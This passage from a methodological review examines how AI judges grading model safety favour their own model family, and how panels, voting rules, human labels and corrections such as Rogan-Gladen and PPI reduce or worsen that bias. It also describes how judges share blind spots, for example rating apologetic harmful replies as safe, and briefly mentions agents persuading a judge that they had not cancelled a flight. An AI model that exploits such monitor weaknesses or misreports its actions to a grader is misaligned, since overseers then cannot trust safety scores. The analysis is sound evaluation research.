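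The scoring also limited how much GPT-5.4 could favour particular agents. In about half the tasks, an agent had to pass both the judge and a program that checked which actions it had taken. In those tasks, an agent that had cancelled a flight could not pass by convincing the judge that it hadn't.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* comes closer to a proper comparison. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 gave GPT-5's answers very similar scores for social bias, and Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar pattern on answers by Kimi K2, an unrelated model. This is further evidence against a large effect. But the check covered only questions about sex, and most scores were so close that a small effect would be hard to see.

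In *ADVERSA*, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 judged attacks on one another and on themselves. This is a good design for testing self-preference, but the study covered only 15 conversations, about five per attacked model if divided equally. The researchers say this was too few to establish any difference, and they leave open whether models favour their own safety responses.

### Do some developers' judges show more favour?

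Which judges appear to favour their own family varies from study to study. Claude judges appear to do so in Keeman and Keeman's data, but showed almost no favour in *DistressBench* or in the studies by Petrova and Burden and by Rhodes and Singer. Gemini has the largest raw gap in the table, yet its estimated favour was close to zero in *DistressBench*.

Results for GPT judges are somewhat more consistent when they grade agents. They were more lenient towards their own family in both ODCV-Bench and *INFUSE*, though the ODCV-Bench result comes from very few runs. In the psychological-safety ratings, GPT showed no favour towards its own family after the correction for severity.

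These studies used different model versions, instructions and definitions of safety, so their disagreement is not surprising. A tester therefore cannot choose a judge based on how its developer's models have judged in other studies. A Claude judge that treated 25 models fairly on crisis support might still favour Claude models in a test of coding agents.

### Why a test with author labels is not enough

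In the label tests described earlier, researchers changed only the stated author of each text. A judge may seem impartial if its scores stay the same whether or not the text carries its family's name.

But such a test measures only the effect of the label. Suppose that a judge's score for a response from its own family is

score = quality + style bonus + label bonus,

where the style bonus is any undeserved credit for writing that the judge finds familiar. The response has the same style both times, so subtracting one score from the other removes the style bonus along with the quality:

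(quality + style bonus + label bonus) − (quality + style bonus) = label bonus.

If the judge adds 0.3 points for a familiar style and nothing for the label, the test measures a bias of zero. But the judge still overrates its family by 0.3 points in ordinary evaluations, where responses have no labels.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that, on one set of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them, even though no names were shown. The paper therefore describes the effect as an affinity for a model's own output. Naming the model that wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8%. The Qwen judge showed the bias even though Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

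The 8% figure comes from rankings of medical answers, so it may not apply to verdicts about harm. The problem with the test follows from the subtraction, so it applies to those verdicts too. To rule out favour towards a family's style, a tester needs one of the other methods described earlier, such as comparing several judges on the same responses.

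## Does a panel of judges from several families remove the bias?

Judges favour models from their own developer in some studies but not in others, so testers often use several judges instead of one. A panel drawn from different families reduces the effect of each judge's bias towards its own family, but it doesn't remove errors that the judges share. The common safeguard of barring judges from grading their own family can also introduce a new bias.

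### The original case for panels

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed panels at a time when GPT-4 was the usual judge. They combined three smaller models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They used the majority vote when the judges marked answers right or wrong, and the average when the judges gave scores from 1 to 5, because three judges often produced no clear majority on that scale.

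On three sets of factual questions, the panel's chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel cost about an eighth to a seventh as much to run as GPT-4.

When comparing models, it matters more whether a judge is equally generous to all of them. To measure this, the researchers took each rated model's accuracy according to the judge and subtracted its accuracy according to humans. A judge that was equally generous to every model would show the same difference each time, so the spread of these differences measures differential error. The standard deviation was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the highest of any judge. On one set of questions, each model that served as a judge rated itself more generously than any other judge did.

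Judging these question-answering tests was easier than most safety judging because each judge had a correct reference answer and only had to check whether the model's answer matched it.

### What averaging does to favouritism

Suppose a panel has k judges, each from a different family, and each adds g points to the safety scores of its own family's models. Averaging the judges' scores then adds g/k points to the scores of every family that has a judge. With three judges and g = 6, each of those families gains 2 points. The gains cancel in comparisons between these families, but all their scores are still too high.

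The cancellation fails if some judges favour their families more than others do. If judge A adds g_A points and judge B adds g_B, the false gap between their families is

(g_A − g_B) / k.

Awuni and colleagues measured lifts in pairwise comparisons ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. If each judge on a four-member panel added that amount to its own family's scores, the averaged scores would be 2.1 points too high for Gemma and 0.85 too high for Llama, a false gap of 1.25 points. That would still be a large improvement over the Gemma judge alone, which would create a false gap of 8.4 points.

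A family with no judge on the panel gains nothing, so it falls g/k points behind the families that have one. This is common because benchmarks usually cover more developers than they have judges. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, for example, used judges from three developers to grade models from eleven. If two judges come from the same family, that family gains 2g/k, which makes the imbalance worse.

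### Should a judge skip its own family?

Many researchers bar judges from grading themselves or other models in their family. This removes direct favouritism, but different models are then graded by different panels.

Suppose judges A, B and C favour no model but differ in severity. On a scale where higher means safer, A adds 0.6 points to every score, B adds nothing and C subtracts 0.6. They grade four equally safe models, one from each judge's family and one from a fourth family, D, which has no judge. The table shows the error in each model's average score.

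| Who grades | A's model | B's model | C's model | D's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three judges grade every model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each judge skips its own family | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Each judge skips its own family, after correction for severity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's model loses points because exclusion takes the lenient judge off its panel, and C's model gains because it no longer faces the strict one. The result is a false gap of 0.6 points between two equally safe models. In general, the score of A's model minus that of C's is wrong by

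(C's shift − A's shift) / (k − 1),

which here is (−0.6 − 0.6) / 2 = −0.6.

Exclusion can therefore do more harm than the favouritism it prevents. If each judge in the example also added 0.3 points for its own family, keeping all three judges would put A, B and C only 0.1 points ahead of D and leave no false gap between A, B and C.

Real judges differ enough in severity for this to matter. In the psychological-safety ratings by Keeman and Keeman, Gemini gave scores that averaged 0.89 points higher than Claude's. If that gap reflected a constant difference in severity, excluding each judge from grading its own family's model would, by itself, put Google's model about 0.45 points too low relative to Anthropic's.

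A tester can correct for this by first estimating each judge's severity and subtracting it from that judge's scores. In the example, the tester could estimate severity from the scores for D's model, because all three judges graded it and none is related to it. Judge A scored it 0.6 points above the panel's average and judge C scored it 0.6 below. Subtracting these differences from each judge's other scores brings every error to zero, with or without favouritism.

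This correction works only if every judge grades a reasonable number of unrelated models. If a judge graded only D's model, its reaction to that model's style would look like general severity. Like the difference of differences, the correction also assumes that a judge shifts every score by the same amount.

Excluding a model from judging itself can also change the voting rule. In ODCV-Bench, Li and colleagues took the median of four judges for most models, but for the four models that also served as judges, they took the median of the other three. Two votes for misconduct are enough for a misconduct verdict with three judges, but usually not with four.

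The judges split evenly on 3.5% of runs. Removing one judge at random from an even split leaves a majority for misconduct half the time, so excluding judges from grading their own runs would raise a typical model's misconduct rate by up to about 1.75 points even if no judge favoured any model. The six verdicts that depended on the judge's own vote, 1.9% of the judges' own runs, are therefore weak evidence of favouritism. A tester can avoid this problem by using the same number of judges for every model.

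### Mean, median or majority vote?

The voting rule affects how much one biased judge can change a result. Suppose three judges score a response from 0 to 5, and a score below 2.5 counts as a safety failure. The table shows what happens when one judge belongs to the rated model's family.

| Two outside judges | Judge from the model's family | Mean | Median | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 5 | 3.0, pass | 2, fail | Fail |
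| 2 and 3 | 5 | 3.3, pass | 3, pass | Pass |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2.3, fail | 2, fail | Fail |

A single very generous score can pull the mean over the cutoff even when both outside judges report a failure. The median and the majority vote resist this, but if the outside judges disagree, the third judge decides the outcome.

When three judges decide yes/no verdicts by majority vote, one judge's extra leniency can change the result only when the other two split. Voting therefore protects best when the other two are accurate, because they then rarely split on harmful responses. Suppose that two outside judges each independently catch 80% of harmful responses, and that the third judge would also catch 80% if it were unbiased, but catches only 50% of those from its own family. The outside judges split on 32% of harmful responses, so the panel's sensitivity to harmful responses from that family falls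 by 0.30 × 0.32, or 9.6 points, barely less than the 10-point fall in the three judges' average sensitivity. If the outside judges each caught 95%, they would split on only 9.5% of harmful responses, and the same 30-point drop in the third judge's sensitivity would lower the panel's by less than 3 points.

Keeman and Keeman object to averaging for a related reason. They argue that a diverse panel reduces random variation but does not correct a judge that consistently misses serious failures. In their study, Claude flagged 30.8% of the crisis-handling scores as failures and GPT flagged 26.7%, but Gemini flagged only 9.7%. An equal-weight average includes the high scores Gemini gave to failures it missed. The reply to the user holding blades received an average crisis-handling score above 3, which is higher than the failure cutoff of 2.5.

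The objection is strongest when a tester wants to know how often one model fails. If the judges miss the same share of every model's failures, that alone does not reverse a ranking.

Keeman and Keeman's alternative is to weight the judges differently for each criterion, guided by one psychologist's ratings. For crisis handling, Gemini gets a weight of 10% and the other two judges get 45% each. But a larger weight also increases the effect of a judge's favouritism. If a judge inflates its own family's score by g, a weight of w adds w × g to the panel's score for that family. Claude gets a weight of 60% on empathy, so any favour it showed Anthropic's model on that criterion would count for almost twice as much as in an equal average.

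### How panels performed in experiments

Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges, the largest from each family in their study. On the programming tests, they compared the panel's HSPP ratio, where 1 means equal treatment, with each judge's own.

| Rated model | Ratio when it judged itself | Ratio for the panel, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 (0.34 to 0.48) |
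| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 (0.41 to 0.55) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 (0.80 to 1.11) |
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 (3.64 to 4.69) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 (1.11 to 1.48) |

The panel greatly reduced the ratio for GPT-5 but left it well above 1. GPT-5's self-preference cannot fully explain the remainder, because a majority of five needs three votes. Each failure that the panel wrongly passed therefore got votes from at least two judges from other families. GPT-5's bugs may have been harder to spot, or the judges may share a preference for programs like GPT-5's. The low ratios for Gemma and Llama fit the first explanation, if models that are weaker at coding make more obvious mistakes. On the IFEval instructions, the panel lowered GPT-5's ratio from 1.47 to 1.10, but none of the changes there was statistically significant.

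The analysis by Pombal and colleagues doesn't support their further conclusion that including accurate judges reduces a panel's bias more than including many families. For 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges, they used accuracy, size and the number of families to predict the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the panel's combined verdict. Panels with more accurate members had higher average ratios, meaning more self-preference. This fits with GPT-5 being both the most accurate programming judge and the one with the highest ratio, but it doesn't show which panels are fairest.

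In the pairwise study by Awuni and colleagues, changing the panel often changed the winner. They compared other panels with a balanced panel of four judges, one from each family. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates reached a different outcome from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons (16.4% to 20.8%). Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family.

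Favouritism accounts for only part of these changes. The Gemma judge alone disagreed with the balanced panel 58.3% of the time, but it mostly chose whichever answer came first. The balanced panel is also an imperfect reference. When two human annotators agreed on a verdict, the panel matched them 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant provide the most direct evidence on safety, though they studied how judges react to style rather than whether judges favour models from their own family. They compared three panels that decided by majority vote. One contained the larger model from each family, another the smaller models, and the third only Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose these three partly because some of the models' biases ran in opposite directions. For example, Llama tended to favour the response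 it saw first, and Claude the second.

This last panel was the least affected by the artifacts, but apologies and response order still influenced it. This may be because two of its three judges shared each bias. Llama and Claude strongly preferred apologetic copies, and Llama and Command R Plus favoured the first response when comparing different models.

All three panels agreed with human annotators 70% or 71% of the time, so a tester comparing them on that measure alone would have had no reason to pick the most robust one. Choosing judges with opposing biases requires measuring those biases first.

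### Why nine judges can be worth about two

A majority vote is most useful when judges make mistakes on different items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the mistakes of nine models from seven families overlap. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 human annotators served as the reference label.

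Kohli calculated how many fully independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

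When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Choosing judges from different families helped little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

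These were language tasks, not safety ratings. The human annotators disagreed on many of the sentence pairs, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable minority answers. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 votes.

A low number of effective votes does not mean that the panel fails to dilute family favour. If only one of nine judges favours a family, averaging still cuts that favour to a ninth, however similar the judges' other mistakes are. The mistakes they have in common are the ones that remain. If v is the variance of a typical judge's error and c is the average covariance between two judges' errors, then averaging m judges leaves a variance of

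c + (v − c) / m.

With v = 1 and c = 0.4, three judges reduce the variance to 0.60, nine to 0.47 and thirty-two to 0.42. Adding more judges never brings it below 0.4. Averaging also doesn't remove a constant shift that all the judges share.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found this levelling-off with real judges. On three language tasks like Kohli's, 32 models were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 effective votes. It also found that the most accurate judges do not make the best panel. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two of the top judges with weaker ones made the panel's errors considerably more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. A tester building a panel should therefore look for judges that make different mistakes, and cannot identify them from a list of developers' names.

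### Why agreement cannot rule out a shared bias

Researchers often report high agreement between judges as evidence that a panel is reliable. But agreement depends only on the differences between judges, and an error they share does not appear in those differences. If two judges score the same response as

judge 1 = true score + shared error + own error 1
judge 2 = true score + shared error + own error 2,

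then subtracting one from the other leaves only own error 1 − own error 2. If every judge overlooks harm that follows an apology, they will agree closely while all making apologetic models look too safe.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 to grade ten models on diagnosis, reasoning and patient safety. The judges agreed so closely that the median of their scores had no clear advantage over the mean. But the panel was consistently stricter than human experts, and the researchers could see this only because they had expert scores for comparison.

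Judges can also agree closely because they give nearly everything the same score. In Keeman and Keeman's study, agreement on consistency of tone was 0.81 by one common measure, the highest of the six criteria. It was only 0.28 by another measure, which depends more on whether judges separate good responses from bad ones, because all three judges gave almost every message a 4 or 5.

High agreement doesn't even rule out favouritism by a single judge when harm is rare. Suppose 30 of a model's 1,000 responses are harmful. The outside judges flag all 30, but the judge from the model's family passes 10 of them. The judges still agree on 99% of the responses, but the harm rate measured by the family judge is 2% instead of 3%.

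The few disagreements are more informative. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to decide whether AI reviewers had detected errors planted in scientific papers. To check for favouritism, the researchers measured how often the lone dissenter in a two-to-one vote came from the reviewer's own family. If family made no difference and the judges were equally generous, this would happen about a third of the time. A judge that favoured its family would cast the only "detected" vote more often than that, and the only "not detected" vote less often.

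For a safety panel, the equivalent warning sign is a judge that is often the only one to call its own family's responses safe. The tester should compare this with how often the same judge is alone in calling other families' responses safe, since a lenient judge will often be alone whichever model it grades. This check cannot detect a bias that all the judges share, because they would not disagree over it, so finding such a bias requires a standard from outside the panel.

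## Can human labels or other methods correct the error?

Human labels can expose errors that every judge on a panel shares. Testers have people label a sample of responses, then use those labels to correct the judge's verdicts on the rest. Two statistical methods do this, and both can remove differential error, but only if the sample covers every rated model, which usually means hundreds of labels per model. Other methods change the judge or the text it reads. They cost less, but the evidence for them is weaker.

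### Correcting with the judge's error rates

The Rogan-Gladen estimator dates from 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the earlier equation for the reported harm rate,

reported rate = (1 − m)p + a(1 − p),

and solves it for the true rate:

p = (reported rate − a) / (1 − m − a).

The labelled sample gives the judge's two error rates: m, the share of harmful responses that it passed, and a, the share of harmless responses that it flagged. Subtracting a removes the false alarms that even a perfectly safe model would get. Dividing by 1 − m − a, which is Youden's J, then reverses the shrinkage that the judge's mistakes cause.

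Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this estimator for model judges. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty from both the labelled sample and the test itself. In one example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, they need about 200 labels for an interval narrower than ten points. This case is favourable because the corrected rate is zero and the interval cannot extend below zero.

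### Adding the gap between humans and the judge

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips the error rates and corrects the average directly. Counting a harmful verdict as 1 and a harmless one as 0,

corrected rate = judge's average on unlabelled responses + average of (human label − judge label) on labelled responses.

If people call 10% of the sample harmful and the judge calls 12.5% of it harmful, the tester subtracts 2.5 points from the judge's rate on the rest.

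A refinement called PPI++ lets the tester decide how much to rely on the judge:

corrected rate = human average on labelled responses + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled responses − judge's average on labelled responses).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The tester chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, which is close to 0 when the judge's verdicts carry little information. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the basic version has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples.

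### Why each model needs its own labels

In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, the true harm rates were 10% for model A and 20% for model B, but a judge from B's family reported 12.5% and 9.6%. The table shows the results of both corrections, assuming a sample large enough to measure the judge's errors exactly.

| | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10.0% | 20.0% | +10.0 points |
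| Judge's reported rate | 12.5% | 9.6% | −2.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for each model | 10.0% | 20.0% | +10.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, A's labels used for both | 10.0% | 6.1% | −3.9 |
| PPI, labels for each model | 10.0% | 20.0% | +10.0 |
| PPI, A's labels used for both | 10.0% | 7.1% | −2.9 |

The Rogan-Gladen calculation for B, using B's own labels, gives (0.096 − 0.02) / 0.38 = 0.20. With A's error rates it gives (0.096 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.061, so the correction makes the false gap larger. Sharing labels under PPI subtracts the same 2.5 points from both models and leaves the false gap unchanged.

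Using the same human labels to correct a judge's scores for several models saves labelling whenever a new model comes out. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimator stays valid when the labelled sample and the test contain different shares of positive cases, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge that favours one model family violates this condition because its error rates differ between families.

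Fiedler studied how badly the shared correction can then fail. Written for harm rates, the error in a model's corrected rate is

[p × (difference in sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (difference in false-positive rate)] / J,

where each difference is the judge's rate on this model minus the borrowed rate, and J comes from the borrowed rates. For B this is [0.2 × (−0.40) + 0.8 × (−0.03)] / 0.75, or −13.9 points. The judge's extra leniency towards B was worth 10.4 points before the correction, and dividing by J enlarged it. A judge with a J of 0.25 would multiply such an error by four.

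Switching estimators does not avoid this. Fiedler proves that PPI++ can recover one model's rate from another model's labels only by setting λ to 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

Fiedler also simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracy differed by five points. When the judge's J differed by only 0.05 between the models, the shared correction's 95% intervals contained the true gap too rarely, even for judges of moderate quality. When J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, the shared correction was more biased than the raw verdicts. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections removed much of the bias but became very imprecise for weak judges. Intervals from PPI++ with separate labels contained the true gap close to the intended 95% of the time throughout.

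### A corrected comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler then tested the corrections on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed. The judges decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer, and the answer key provided the correct labels.

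The labelled sample was a random third of the questions. For the shared correction, Fiedler used only the labels on Qwen's answers, treating Gemma 3 as a new model whose answers nobody had labelled. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | Biology, Mistral judge | Biology, Gemma judge | Maths, Mistral judge | Maths, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
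| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels (twice as many) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
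| PPI++, separate labels (same total as shared) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| PPI++, separate labels (twice as many) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was better than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it well behind, and the shared correction put it two to three times further behind. Both judges had accepted about 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers and about 98% of Qwen's, so a panel of the two would have kept the error. Family preference cannot explain this, because Mistral Large is unrelated to either model and the Gemma judge accepted a smaller share of correct answers from the model in its own family.

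In biology, PPI++ with separate labels got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. Fiedler attributes this to the judges' poor quality, but that explanation is incomplete because PPI++ should fall back on the human labels when a judge is uninformative. The four estimates also rely on the same split of the questions, so their errors are not independent.

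On maths, the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were almost tied. Maths had looked safer beforehand because J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the difference in J between the models was not statistically significant for either judge. Fiedler therefore treats J and its difference between models only as warning signs for ruling a comparison out, not as grounds for approving it.

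A raw gap between two models' scores can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large greatly overrated both models but put the difference between them at 2.5 points, when it was really 2.6. This example comes from exam answers rather than safety verdicts, but the same algebra applies to both.

### How many labels does a comparison need?

A standard approximation gives the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference D at the usual 5% significance level:

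labels per model = 7.85 × (v_A + v_B) / D²,

where v is the variance of a single labelled result for each model. For an error rate e, v is e(1 − e). The table applies the formula to a five-point difference in error.

| Difference to detect | Labels per model |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 5% on one model and 10% on the other | 430 harmless responses |
| Miss rate of 20% on one model and 25% on the other | 1,090 harmful responses |
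| Signed bias that differs by five points, if judge and humans disagree on 10% of responses | 630 random responses |

The last row matters most for a ranking, because the difference in signed bias is how much the judge distorts the gap. The first two rows show which kind of mistake is responsible. A ten-point difference needs about a quarter as many labels, and Crayton similarly calculates that 292 negative responses per group are needed for false-positive rates around 20% to 30%.

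Checking the judge can take almost as much human labeling as grading without it. By the same formula, grading with human labels alone would take about 680 labels per model to detect a gap between harm rates of 10% and 15%. The judge saves more labeling when it rarely disagrees with people, or when the tester can reuse the labels to check several judges on the same responses.

A small labelled sample can make a correction too imprecise to be useful. Crayton's separate corrections, which used 48 labelled responses per prompt condition, reduced a difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

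Adding the judge's verdicts does reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) combined 30 human-labelled search queries with Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 more. This cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels would have achieved alone. Using 3,000 extra queries instead of 60,000 worked almost as well, so adding more judge verdicts cannot keep reducing the need for human labels.

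Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge each answer ten times. On a balanced set of correct and incorrect answers, the ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones, because a judge that misjudges an answer tends to misjudge it again.

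### Sampling for rare harms

If 2% of a model's responses are harmful, a random sample would need about 54,500 labels to include the 1,090 harmful ones in the table. Testers can instead label more of the responses that are likely to be harmful, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose a judge flags 400 of a model's 10,000 responses. People label 200 of the flagged responses and find 120 harmful, then label 400 of the 9,600 responses the judge passed and find 4 harmful. Each labeled response represents 2 responses in the flagged group and 24 in the passed group, so the estimated number of harmful responses is 120 × 2 + 4 × 24 = 336.

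| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 20.7% | 3.4% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 97% | 71% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 16.8% | 1.7% |

Without weights, the judge appears to catch nearly all harmful responses, because people reviewed half of the responses it flagged but only one in 24 of those it passed. The weighted sensitivity is imprecise because it is based on only four missed responses, and finding a fifth would lower it to 67%. A tester can find more misses by oversampling responses that this judge passed but a judge from another family flagged. The tester still needs a random sample of the responses both judges passed, because otherwise the estimate will leave out harm that neither judge noticed.

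Crayton shows that an automatic scorer can perform much worse on a deliberately difficult sample than on a balanced one. The scorer's F1 score was 0.669 on 550 responses chosen to include many hard cases, compared with 0.916 on the balanced sample.

### When people disagree or share the judge's bias

Both corrections move the judge's rate towards the human rate, so they preserve any mistakes that people make. Lee and colleagues assume that human raters agree or that some rule settles their disagreements, but real raters often differ. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), three experts grouped answers of similar quality, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.64 out of 1.

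Mistakes in the human labels distort the corrected gap just as a judge's mistakes distort the raw one. For example, if people overlook harm after a polite apology, models that apologise often will still look too safe after the correction.

There is little evidence on whether people react to a model family's style. In the study of safety classifiers by Eiras and colleagues, human labels almost never changed when a model rewrote responses in other formats. This suggests that large format changes have little effect on human labels, but the sample was small and the styles did not come from different families. Mahbub and Feng paid 30 people to compare 500 answers with versions in which two words had changed, and the raters saw no difference in quality. A two-word change is too small to show how people react to a family's overall style.

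A direct test would have people label the same harmful and harmless content written in the styles of several model families. Until that test is done, testers can hide the developer's name from labelers, have at least two people label each response, and check whether labelers disagree more often about some families' responses than others.

### Changing the text the judge reads

The remaining methods are meant to make the judge itself fairer. None of the experiments below tested them on verdicts about whether a response was harmful.

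Hiding the author's name is easy and removes no useful information, but it does not correct for the effects of style and shared mistakes.

Mahbub and Feng paraphrased answers by swapping in synonyms, which made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. But it could also make a judge less likely to choose its own correct ones. Across both kinds of case, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three. The largest gain was 5.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest loss was 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger judges.

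They also had an outside model restyle programs written by two Llama judges and discarded any rewrite that changed a program's output. The judges' accuracy on their own faulty programs rose or stayed the same against all six rival models. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%.

Programs suit this method because a computer can check that the rewritten version does the same thing. No such test exists for a harmful response, and a paraphrasing model might drop a dangerous detail or refuse to rewrite it. Mahbub and Feng also changed only one answer in each pair, but a fair safety comparison would require paraphrasing every model's responses. A tester who tries this should have people label a sample from each model family before and after rewriting.

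### Changing how the judge decides

Asking a judge to reason before its verdict has given mixed results. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their comparison between a judge's own bad answers and other models' bad answers with step-by-step reasoning. Self-preference fell in some cases but rose for Qwen models and on a broad multiple-choice test. Longer reasoning can still be worth using because it may make verdicts more accurate.

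Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, instead of choosing an overall winner. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and they report that the judges could still tell good answers from bad. They measured the bias on pairs that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as about equal, so any preference those two models share could affect which pairs counted as equal. The method also needs a pair of answers, while most safety judges grade one answer at a time.

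Activation steering changes the judge's internal activations. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B's activations during biased and unbiased choices between news summaries, and used the difference to steer the model away from bias. Three of their four versions of the method reversed 97% of the choices in which the judge had wrongly preferred its own summary. But they also reversed 47% to 93% of the choices in which it had rightly preferred its own, and 20% to 50% of those in which it had rightly preferred the other model's.

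Steering therefore removed much of the judge's useful signal along with the bias. Fine-tuning the judge reversed fewer of the wrong choices (49%), but it reversed only 8% to 11% of the right ones. A written warning about self-preference corrected none of the wrong choices. The experiment tested only one judge and did not check how often that judge picked other models' inferior summaries, so some of the apparent bias may have been ordinary error. Roytburg and colleagues raise this concern about such remedies in general.

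*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the scores after the judges have voted. It uses Elo ratings, which rise with each win and fall with each loss. A small neural network changes how much each comparison counts, and is trained without human labels to move every judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges. Before the adjustment, judges rated themselves between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did. Afterwards the range was 15% lower to 4% higher.

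That narrowing is partly built in, because the network is trained to reduce disagreement. The rise in the ratings' average correlation with human rankings, from 0.65 to 0.81, is better evidence for the method. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make a fair judge slightly less accurate and can reinforce a bias that most judges share. If most judges reward apologies, for example, it would shift the ratings of a judge that doesn't toward theirs.

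### What a comparison should report

These corrections and experiments suggest what readers need from a safety comparison across families. Several of the items follow Fiedler's and Crayton's own recommendations.

- The judge's exact version, instructions and cutoff, and any known link to the rated models, including training on one another's outputs.
- Each judge's harm rate for each model, before any averaging or voting.
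- The number of human labels for each model, how the tester chose the responses, and any weights.
- The judge's sensitivity, false-positive rate and J for each model, with intervals.
- The raw and corrected difference between models, the correction method, whether models shared labels, and an interval that includes uncertainty from the labelled sample.
- How often the human raters disagreed about each model, and whether they knew who had developed it.
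- Whether the order of the models changes with a different judge. If it does, or if the corrected interval includes zero, the report should say that the test did not establish which model is safer.
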